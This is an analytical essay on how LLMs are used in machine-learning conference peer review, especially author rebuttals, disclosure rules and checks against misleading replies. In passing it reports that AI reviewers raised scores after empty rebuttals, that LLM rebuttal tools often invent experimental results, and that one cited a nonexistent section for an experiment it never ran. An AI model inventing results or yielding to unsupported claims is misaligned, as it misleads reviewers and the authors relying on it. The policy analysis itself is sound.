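Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 65 (15.3%) said an LLM had helped them understand, evaluate or respond to the authors' rebuttal, a use the policy did not explicitly address. The survey option is very broad, covering both asking an LLM what a term means and asking it whether the authors are right. Only the second use resembles the experiments in which AI reviewers gave way to empty rebuttals.

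Among area chairs, 46.9% had used an LLM, and 72 of them described how. Nine had used it to engage with rebuttals, four to draft parts of a meta-review, and 33 to bring together the reviewers' views during the discussion. The last use may matter more, because authors have replied by then and a chair who pastes in the whole thread also gives the LLM the rebuttals.

Nearly half of these chairs used generative AI, even though ICML's published instructions ban it for chairs. Evidently the instructions did not reach every chair. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* says that chairs received no specific guidance on LLMs. Of the chairs who explained why they had not used one, 30.5% gave policy reasons, including uncertainty about whether it was allowed.

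Of the chairs who used LLMs, about 73% said they had saved time and 68.5% thought their meta-reviews were better, though they were judging their own work. One chair who chose not to use one said that checking an LLM's work was "about as time consuming as just doing the AC work without it".

The survey had no question about how authors wrote their rebuttals. About 1,000 respondents had also submitted papers to the conference, so one more question would have given a first estimate of how often authors used AI for rebuttals.

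### Did the policy change any decisions?

To compare its two policies on reviewers' use of LLMs, ICML randomly assigned the conservative one to 10% of the papers whose authors accepted either. It accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores after the rebuttals were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Allowing reviewers some LLM help therefore didn't noticeably change how easy the committee was to persuade.

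That result is much weaker evidence about LLM use than about the policy, because so many reviewers ignored the policy. ICML also compared scores on 940 papers that had reviews from randomly assigned reviewers under both policies. The average difference in score was 0.002, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 either way. But the share of reviews in which the detector found AI text was only 13 percentage points higher under the permissive policy. If LLM use changed scores only in those extra reviews, the interval for its effect on a single review would be about eight times as wide, or roughly half a point either way.

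The gap in self-reported LLM use in the survey is 69 percentage points (91.5% against 22.5%), which would narrow the interval to about a tenth of a point. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and half a point is about how much the AI reviewers changed their scores after a rebuttal without evidence.

### Do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

If AI-assisted reviewers had a soft spot for AI-written text, AI-written rebuttals might benefit too. Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of favouritism towards papers. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, the average scores seemed to show it:

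| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers in general, and the increase was 0.38 points larger when the paper was also AI-assisted. Sharma and colleagues then compared AI-assisted reviews with other reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had both. The extra increase for AI-assisted papers fell to about 0.1 points, with only weak evidence that it was real.

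AI-assisted reviews appeared to favour AI-assisted papers mostly because they scored weak papers leniently. When another reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. AI-assisted papers gained more from this leniency because they made up 6.2% of these weak papers but only 2.2% of the papers that another reviewer had scored 8 or more.

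Sharma and colleagues did not analyse rebuttals. They had only the final scores, because OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviewing, had overwritten the earlier ones, so their numbers already include any effect of AI-written replies. Still, leniency towards weak papers is a bad sign, since those papers presumably have the most real flaws to explain away.

The study did find some reassuring evidence that chairs weren't simply copying an LLM's verdicts. When GPT-4o made its own decisions from the same reviews, it agreed with the conference on 76.9% of papers whose meta-review looked human-written and 68.9% of those whose meta-review looked AI-assisted. Copying should have made agreement higher in the AI-assisted group.

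Reviewers who rely on similar LLMs may also raise similar objections. Gusev compared pairs of ICLR reviews of the same paper and measured the share of problems in the shorter list that also appeared in the other. The average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. In those two years, pairs of reviews that MELD had flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs. Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, so detectable AI text doesn't fully explain the increase. When two reviewers share an objection, a single reply from the authors can satisfy or mislead both.

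### The ICLR 2026 score reset

On 27 November 2025, during the discussion period, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview was exposing the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but people had already scraped the details of more than ten thousand papers, 45% of the conference. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered several of them bribes. ICLR also received reports that people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November.

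By the following night, OpenReview had reset the text of the reviews as well as the scores, and every paper had a new area chair. The new chairs had to read the original reviews and the comments from both sides, then write their meta-reviews by 6 January. ICLR put them in groups of three so they could consult each other on hard cases.

ICLR argued that this was no major departure, because chairs always have to weigh the authors' response themselves. But normally a reviewer who knows the subject reads the rebuttal first, and the chair can use the revised score to judge whether it answered the criticism. The reset removed those revised scores.

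For example, a reviewer might have asked for a missing ablation, and the authors might have replied that they had now run it and their method still performed best. If the reviewer had written "this resolves my concern", the new chair could read that. If the reviewer had raised the score without comment, or hadn't answered yet, the chair saw only the old score, the old criticism and the authors' reply. This probably happened with many rebuttals, since ICLR's reviewers often reply late or not at all.

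With the discussion frozen, reviewers could not respond to those rebuttals, so the chair had to judge for the meta-review whether they answered the criticism. A well-organised, confident reply could therefore count for more than usual, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Some of the remaining reviewer comments may also have been unreliable, since a reviewer could have written one under pressure before ICLR knew about the leak.

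### What the comparison with earlier years shows

After the decisions, ICLR found that the overall trend of acceptance, given the reviewers' opinions, was similar to that of previous years, and took this as a sign that its approach had worked. It published no figures for the comparison and didn't say whether "opinions" meant only the restored scores or also the written comments.

The comparison could have exposed a gross failure, such as chairs disregarding the reviews, but it can't show that the chairs chose the right papers. If they had accepted 500 flawed papers in place of 500 sound ones with the same scores, the trend would have looked the same. For the same reason, the comparison can't show how much the rebuttals influenced the chairs.

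Losing the revised scores may not have made decisions much more random. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before the discussion and 0.586 after it, so revising the scores hardly improved agreement between the committees. But reviewers on both committees could respond to rebuttals, so the result is little evidence of what happens when that job is left to a chair.

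ICLR's public records would allow a better test. Researchers could check whether pre-rebuttal scores predicted decisions better or worse in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025, using Kargaran and colleagues' scores for the earlier years. If the scores predicted decisions better in 2026, the new chairs probably relied on them and gave the rebuttals little weight. If they predicted decisions worse, the chairs relied more on something else, and the rebuttals would be an obvious candidate. Researchers could then compare 2026 papers with the same scores and no replies from reviewers to see whether those with more persuasive rebuttals were accepted more often.

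### Complaints and defences

The ICML survey recorded many reactions to AI-written text, though to reviews rather than rebuttals. Some respondents objected on principle that "peer review is the responsibility of peers, and not machines". Others found LLM critiques "shallow, unfair". Some worried that LLMs would one day write papers to get past LLM reviewers, and AI-written rebuttals to AI-written reviews would be a smaller case of the same problem.

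Chairs seem to reward length, at least in reviews. At ICML 2026, reviews that were 1,000 characters longer tended to get higher quality ratings from chairs. The longer reviews may have contained more substance, but *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text. If chairs read rebuttals the same way, a long AI-written rebuttal could persuade a chair with a dozen papers to read, even if its length was annoying.

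Authors have reasonable arguments for using AI. A third of the ICML respondents had never spent three years at an institution that worked mainly in English, and a ten-day deadline leaves little time to get the tone of a reply right. Khatri and Patwardhan say their rebuttal tool saves authors effort and "cognitive load", although as its developers they have an interest in promoting it. According to Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing*, most respondents to a *Nature* survey of more than 5,000 researchers thought it acceptable to use AI for editing or translation. They disagreed about using it to draft papers or reviews, and many were unsure what they should disclose.

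Some authors are also answering LLM-generated reviews, and ICLR acknowledged many concerns about low-quality ones in its 2026 round. An author who receives one may see little reason to answer it by hand, and an LLM can help turn an angry first draft into something a chair will read. That is a good argument for using an LLM to improve the tone of a rebuttal, but it doesn't excuse false answers.

ICML let authors require reviewers who used no LLMs, provided they accepted the same ban on their own reviewing. Authors chose this option for 29.4% of main-track papers. The ban did not cover rebuttals, so an author could demand a review written without AI and then use an LLM to answer it.

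### Invented references and results

Conferences have caught LLM fabrications in papers. ICLR found that many 2026 submissions cited publications that did not exist or gave badly wrong details for real ones. Its software compared each reference with bibliographic databases and a web search but raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. ICLR therefore rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had examined it. ICLR describes this check only for submissions, so its results do not show how often rebuttals contain invented references.

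Invented results are a greater danger in rebuttals because reviewers often ask for new experiments. Ma and colleagues, who built a rival system, say that systems trained to write a rebuttal in one step often fabricate experimental results. Their claim is about how these systems behave rather than about a conference case. A conference would struggle to document a real case without the submitting authors' code and data or a confession.

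## Disclosure rules and checks against misleading rebuttals

Several conferences have rules that could apply to an invented result in a rebuttal. But organisers wrote most of these rules for papers and reviews, and authors often can't tell from them whether to disclose that an LLM drafted a rebuttal.

### Rules that stop at the paper

For its 2026 conference, ICLR told authors to disclose any use of an LLM. Read literally, that includes rebuttals, but ICLR's examples cover only research, papers, reviews and meta-reviews. It also asked authors to disclose in the paper and on the submission form, both of which they submit before receiving reviews. Authors could disclose LLM use in a rebuttal by adding a line to a revised paper, though ICLR didn't tell them to.

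The 2027 rules are narrower. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose, for example, that an LLM helped with a proof or interpreted results, but it only recommends disclosing that an LLM drafted parts of the paper. It doesn't mention rebuttals, and even if ICLR extended the rules to them, authors could probably have an LLM draft a reply without having to disclose it.

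ICLR is clearer about who is responsible for falsehoods. If an LLM puts a substantial falsehood in a paper, ICLR treats it as the authors' breach of its Code of Ethics and can desk-reject the paper, which means rejecting it without finishing its review. The code also applies to discussions of papers, but it forbids making false claims "deliberately", and an author who approved an AI draft without noticing an invented experiment could say the mistake was not deliberate. ICLR has explicitly ruled out that defence for papers but not for rebuttals.

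Other conferences leave similar gaps. NeurIPS makes authors responsible for everything in the paper. CVPR lets them use any tool and rejects "an LLM did it" as a defence, but this rule is also about the paper. ICML's LLM policy covers only reviewing. ACL Rolling Review falls under the *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), which covers authors' "works". Its definition of the term includes manuscripts, appendices, code and presentations, but does not mention rebuttals.

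Journal authors usually answer reviewers in a letter submitted with the revised manuscript. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, reviewed 15 policy documents from ten organisations, including the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. COPE asks authors to disclose AI use in manuscripts and holds them responsible for the content. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has asked authors to describe AI use in the cover letter and the submitted work. Neither rule is specifically about replies to reviewers.

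| Rules | Must authors disclose AI use in a rebuttal? | Who answers for false statements? | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Yes, if "any use" includes rebuttals | Authors | Rejection |
| ICLR 2027 | Not mentioned | Authors | Rejection |
| ICML 2026 | Not mentioned | LLM policy covers reviewers only | None for authors in the LLM policy |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Not mentioned | Authors, for the paper | Rejection, loss of publication, later sanctions |
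| ACL Rolling Review | Not mentioned | Authors, for all content they submit | Public correction or, rarely, retraction |
| CVPR 2026 | Not mentioned | Authors, for the paper | Rejection |
| AAAI | Not mentioned in its rebuttal guidance | Authors, under its ethics rules | Rejection |
| COPE | Rule covers manuscripts | Authors | Up to the journal |
| ICMJE | Rule covers cover letters and submitted work | Authors | Up to the journal |

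NeurIPS prohibits attempts to manipulate reviewing, and Cahill and colleagues forbid authors to compromise the fairness of the review process. Either rule could let organisers act on an invented result in a rebuttal, but an author reading the rule beforehand might not realise this.

Misleading rebuttals are harder for outsiders to detect at CVPR than at ICLR, because CVPR never publishes its reviews or author responses. ICLR does, so anyone can compare a rebuttal with the final paper, even years later.

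### Limits on length, links and new results

ACL Rolling Review used to let authors and reviewers talk back and forth. It reports that some authors abused this by posting very long replies, some of them probably auto-generated, and by repeatedly pressing reviewers to respond. It now allows authors one reply to each review and one general reply, all text-only. This is a rare example of a rebuttal rule that organisers adopted partly because of AI text.

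| Venue | Length | Links | New results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Any number of comments, each with a word limit | Anonymous code link allowed | Allowed, with an extra page in the paper |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 10,000 characters per review | Only for code a reviewer requested, through the area chair | Allowed |
| ACL Rolling Review | 5,000 characters per reply | None | Minor ones that answer a reviewer's question |
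| CVPR 2026 | One page | None | Discouraged, and reviewers should disregard them |
| CoRL 2026 | One page | None | No explicit rule |
| AAAI-26 | 2,500 characters in total | None | None, even on request |

A length limit protects reviewers' time, but it doesn't stop authors from using AI, because an LLM can cut a reply to any length. It also affects which claims fit. AAAI (2025) aimed to give each paper five human reviews and one AI review, and authors had to answer all of them in one reply. The limit left about 400 characters, or 65 words, per review. That is plenty for a pointer to a table or for "the reviewer is mistaken", but it may not be enough for a careful explanation.

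CVPR bans links because they can reveal the authors' identity or get around the length limit. Those are good reasons, but the ban also stops authors from showing the code or logs behind a new number. ICLR handles this better by letting authors post a link to an anonymous repository that only reviewers and chairs can see.

CoRL has had one of the strictest rebuttal formats. CoRL (2025) told authors "not to introduce new experimental results". It also told reviewers not to request experiments and said area chairs would not penalize authors for ignoring such requests. CoRL (2026) kept the one-page limit and the ban on links but dropped the explicit ban on new results. Authors may still provide details that reviewers specifically request, which could conceivably include a new number.

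An explicit ban on new experimental results makes rebuttals much easier to check. Nearly every factual claim then has to be about the submitted paper, where the reviewer can look it up. If authors report a new ablation anyway, the reviewer doesn't need to verify it, because the rules already require reviewers to ignore it. The ban also helps authors who can't afford a week of extra computing.

A ban on new results in rebuttals hurts authors whose new results are sound. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a method works only on small datasets, and the authors test it on a large one in three days and find that it works there too. They can't use this result, even though it is their best answer. They may have to submit the paper to another conference months later, where different reviewers may raise different objections.

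In the earlier worked example, 60 of the 100 papers had a real flaw and 40 did not. Suppose one more experiment would settle each case. If the conference bans new results, a reviewer who suspects all 100 papers is wrong about the 40 sound ones. If it allows them, the experiments can clear the 40 sound papers, and the reviewer is wrong only about flawed papers whose authors report a false result that the reviewer believes. The ban therefore reduces mistakes only if the reviewer believes false results for more than 40 of the 60 flawed papers. If only half the sound papers' authors can finish the experiment in time, that threshold falls to 20.

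Most authors presumably don't fabricate results, so fear of fabrication alone doesn't justify a complete ban. AAAI gives a better reason. Reviewers can't properly validate rushed experiments, and these can produce wrong results even when they are reported honestly.

AAAI allows authors to explain why a requested experiment isn't necessary. That seems fair, since reviewers sometimes ask for pointless work, but it lets authors respond with arguments instead of results, and a persuasive LLM may help most with arguments.

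ACL Rolling Review's compromise looks sensible to the extent that a small ablation is easier to describe fully and compare with the paper's existing tables than a whole new method, but a small ablation is also easy to fabricate.

### A page or table for every claim

Conferences could require authors to give a page, table or line number for every factual claim about their paper, and to label everything else as new. None of the conferences in the table seems to require this.

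The rule would make unsupported claims stand out, and a simple program could confirm that each location exists. That check would have caught the placeholder "Section X.Y" in RebuttalAgent's reply about an experiment it couldn't have run. The rule would also make authors look for the evidence, and some would discover that they had misremembered their own paper.

A correct pointer to a table doesn't show that the table answers the criticism. DRPG's reply about hiding images, which cited a good result on a different task, could have passed a check for correct pointers. An LLM can also add thirty pointers in seconds, and no reviewer will check them all. It may be enough to require pointers only for the concerns that could change the decision. NeurIPS area chairs now list these concerns before authors respond.

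Authors cannot point to where a promised change appears, because they have not made it yet. Under AAAI's 2027 instructions, reviewers must not treat a promise to release code or data after acceptance as evidence of reproducibility, and should assume the materials will never appear. Extending this rule to promised experiments would remove most of the reward for empty promises before the decision, whereas the Author Commitment Checklist follows up on promises afterwards. But the rule would be too harsh for small repairs such as defining a symbol in the final version, where reviewers may as well believe the authors.

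### Logs and code for new results

For each new result, authors could upload the code, the settings and the log from the run, with their names hidden.

This check would probably work best on careless authors. Someone who approved an AI draft containing an invented ablation would look for the log and find that there isn't one. The check would also catch a number copied from the wrong run.

An author determined to cheat could have an LLM write a plausible log, or upload one good run and leave out four bad ones. Reviewers would rarely have time to notice, and even a real log doesn't show that the comparison was fair. Some experiments also use private data or need more computing than a conference can provide.

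Organisers could check a random sample instead, but the penalty would then have to be serious. Suppose a false result raises a paper's chance of acceptance from 30% to 50%. The conference audits one in ten accepted papers, always finds the falsehood and withdraws the acceptance. An author who lies still has a 45% chance of ending up with an accepted paper. With no other penalty, organisers would have to audit 40% of accepted papers to remove the advantage of lying.

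Heavier penalties would reduce the number of audits needed, because an author who might be barred from submitting for several years has much more reason to delete an invented number from a rebuttal. NeurIPS can investigate ethics violations after publication, inform the authors' institutions and impose sanctions at future conferences.

### A written reason for each score change

NeurIPS asks reviewers who change their evaluation to revise their review and explain the change. An area chair can learn a lot from a one-sentence explanation. If a reviewer writes "The authors pointed me to Table 5," the chair can check that reason. If the reviewer writes "they ran the missing ablation," the chair learns that the new score depends on an unverified result. The chair learns almost nothing from "the authors gave a thorough response."

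Having to explain a score increase might also stop a reviewer from raising a score out of politeness or fatigue. It won't stop a reviewer who believes a false claim, and one in a hurry can have an LLM write a plausible explanation.

Requiring reviewers to explain only score changes disadvantages authors, because leaving the score alone is then the easiest option. ICML avoids this by asking reviewers for a final justification whether or not they change the score. NeurIPS asks reviewers who haven't changed their minds only to acknowledge that they have read and considered the response.

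NeurIPS also encourages reviewers to state in the original review what would raise or lower their score. This may be the more useful half of the check, because it gives the chair something specific to look for. If a reviewer wrote "I would raise my score if the method still works without the memory module", the chair can see whether the rebuttal contains that evidence or only a confident argument that it isn't needed.

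### Automatic comparison with the paper

Software that compares a rebuttal with the submitted paper can catch contradictions, but it can't tell real new results from invented ones.

Even a good checker would raise many false alarms. Suppose each honest rebuttal makes 20 true claims that the paper supports, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of such claims, independently of one another. About 64% of these rebuttals would have at least one flag. That is tolerable if the chair only has to spend a minute reading each flag, but not if flags count against the authors.

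ICLR already has a simpler tool for checking one common claim, that the paper has been revised. When authors upload a revision during the discussion, ICLR runs a program that shows how it differs from the original PDF. If they write "we have added this ablation to Appendix C" in a rebuttal, a reviewer can see whether Appendix C changed, but not whether anyone ran the ablation.

Organisers would probably have to run a more ambitious checker themselves. Cahill and colleagues forbid reviewers and editors to upload any part of a submission to an AI tool that doesn't preserve privacy.

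### AI-text detection

A detector estimates whether AI wrote a text, not whether the text is true. It would pass a rebuttal containing a number the researcher made up and wrote without AI, and it might flag one that reports a real number with an LLM's help. It can also miss an argument that an LLM supplied and the author reworded.

NeurIPS published unusually detailed tests after using Pangram on its 2026 position papers. That track, unlike the main conference, required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs rejected 178 of the 969 submissions for breaking this rule and asked for evidence that another 123 had complied.

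The detector Pangram divides a text into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and reports the percentage of windows that it classes as AI-generated. A rebuttal of 5,000 characters fills about three such windows, so one misclassified window would change its score by about 33 percentage points. The NeurIPS chairs switched to windows of about 100 words to locate AI text more precisely, but this made the detector miss more of it. All ten test papers written by ChatGPT scored 100% with the normal windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the smaller ones.

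The chairs also had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite ten passages from papers published before ChatGPT in various ways, then tested the results. None of the uses they considered permissible triggered the detector. This is encouraging, but ten passages are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about one in four for a given kind of editing. MELD did much worse when Gusev tried it on polished reviews.

Suppose half of all authors have an LLM polish their rebuttal and a tenth let it supply the argument. If a detector flagged 39.5% of the polished rebuttals, as MELD did with the reviews, and 90% of those with an LLM's argument, about seven in ten of the flagged authors would have used the LLM only to improve their English. A disproportionate number of them would be working in a second language.

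ICLR used AI-text detectors in 2026 to choose papers for closer examination, but acted only if a chair found concrete evidence such as invented references. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues note in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025) that a conference that lets reviewers polish their text with an LLM can no longer use certain detectors to find violations. About 70% of the reviewers they surveyed said they were likely to use LLMs for polishing, so a ban would be unpopular as well as hard to enforce.

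### What disclosure tells a reviewer

Disclosing AI use hardly matters for a grounded claim, because the reviewer can check the claim directly, for example by looking for the ablation in Table 5. Reading "we used an LLM to write this response" might prompt the reviewer to check more carefully, but the reviewer could do that without the disclosure.

Disclosing LLM use could matter more when a rebuttal reports a new result, because some LLMs invent experiments. But a general disclosure doesn't distinguish authors who pasted in their own results and asked for better English from authors who pasted in the review and asked for a reply. If most authors use an LLM for something, the reviewer learns almost nothing from it.

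A statement about where the facts came from would be more useful. For example, authors could declare that every new number comes from an experiment they ran, and that one of them checked the draft against the records. A dishonest author could still sign this, but a careless one would have to think about it. Authors who signed a false statement would also find it harder to claim afterwards that it was an accident.

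ICLR already requires stronger disclosure from its reviewers. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses an LLM to generate or edit part of a review must also submit the assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the LLM. Senior organisers can compare these with the final review, and a substantial mismatch counts as misrepresentation. Authors face no such rule for rebuttals, although they have more to gain than reviewers from a misleading text.

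The same method should work for rebuttals. An organiser who suspected an invented ablation could check whether it appeared in the authors' notes or only in the LLM's draft. The position-paper chairs at NeurIPS similarly required authors who appealed to supply versions of the paper from before and after the AI edits. Notes can't show that an experiment took place, and an author can type a false number into them. They can also contain unpublished ideas that authors don't want to hand over, so a conference might ask authors to keep their notes and request them only in a dispute.

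### Do honest disclosers pay for it?

Li cites a controlled experiment in which readers rated manuscripts lower on average when they knew that AI had helped. The ratings also varied more. Both effects were largest when AI had generated content rather than made minor edits.

Readers gave lower ratings to otherwise identical text when told that an LLM had generated it, so disclosure can hurt an author whose work is just as good. It is less clear whether the readers were being unfair, because knowing that an LLM generated a text may be a reasonable ground for doubt if they can't check the content. The experiment used manuscripts, and nobody seems to have repeated it with rebuttals, where the reviewer has already read the paper and formed a view.

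Li argues that authors who honestly disclose AI use bear a risk that others avoid, so authors learn to disclose less. Of the ten organisations in the review, only the publisher Wiley states that using AI to prepare a manuscript isn't a reason for rejection, and it says this in its guidelines for authors, not in those for reviewers. None has a complaints procedure for authors who think disclosure counted against them. Li proposes adding both this assurance and a complaints procedure, along with guidance on how reviewers should interpret a disclosure.

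Disclosing AI use can sometimes be safer than staying silent, though. In the NeurIPS position-paper track, the chairs rejected papers with a Pangram score of at least 50% if the authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it. If the authors had declared it, the chairs generally took action only at scores of 80% or higher. This policy rewards honesty to some extent, but only if the detector is accurate enough to make silence risky, which is doubtful for an 800-word text.

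Conferences could also show a rebuttal's disclosure only to the organisers. Wiley asks authors to disclose AI use in the cover letter, which only editors see. Reviewers then couldn't mark authors down for the disclosure, and the conference would learn how many authors use AI in rebuttals. Reviewers would lose little, since a bare disclosure barely helps them judge a claim.

### Regulate the falsehood or the tool?

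The main reason to regulate false claims regardless of the tool is that a false result misleads a reviewer just as badly whether a person or an AI made it up. Such a rule also doesn't penalise researchers who have a correct answer but need help with the English, and it lets organisers base a case on evidence about the claim rather than on a detector's estimate of whether AI wrote the prose. ICLR's position in 2026 was close to this. It required disclosure, but it would act on a detector's flag only after a chair had found something concretely wrong.

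Organisers will rarely catch a false new result, for the reasons above, so they may want to control how authors produce rebuttals instead. The chairs of the NeurIPS position-paper track make the related argument that authors can produce AI text with little effort, and reviewers then have to work out whether anyone verified it. Reviewers can't tell an author who follows the rules carefully from one who didn't read the draft.

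A rule against falsehoods also does not cover a rebuttal that offers no evidence and makes no checkable statement. Limits on length and on the number of replies can at least prevent authors from sending pages of such text.

A general ban on AI-written rebuttals seems like a mistake. Organisers couldn't enforce it reliably, and honest authors would give up help that others kept using. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It would hold authors responsible for every factual statement in a rebuttal, including any that an LLM added without their noticing. It would also require them to keep the notes and logs behind each new result until the conference had finished its audits. ICLR could adopt the first requirement by adding the word "rebuttals" to an existing policy.
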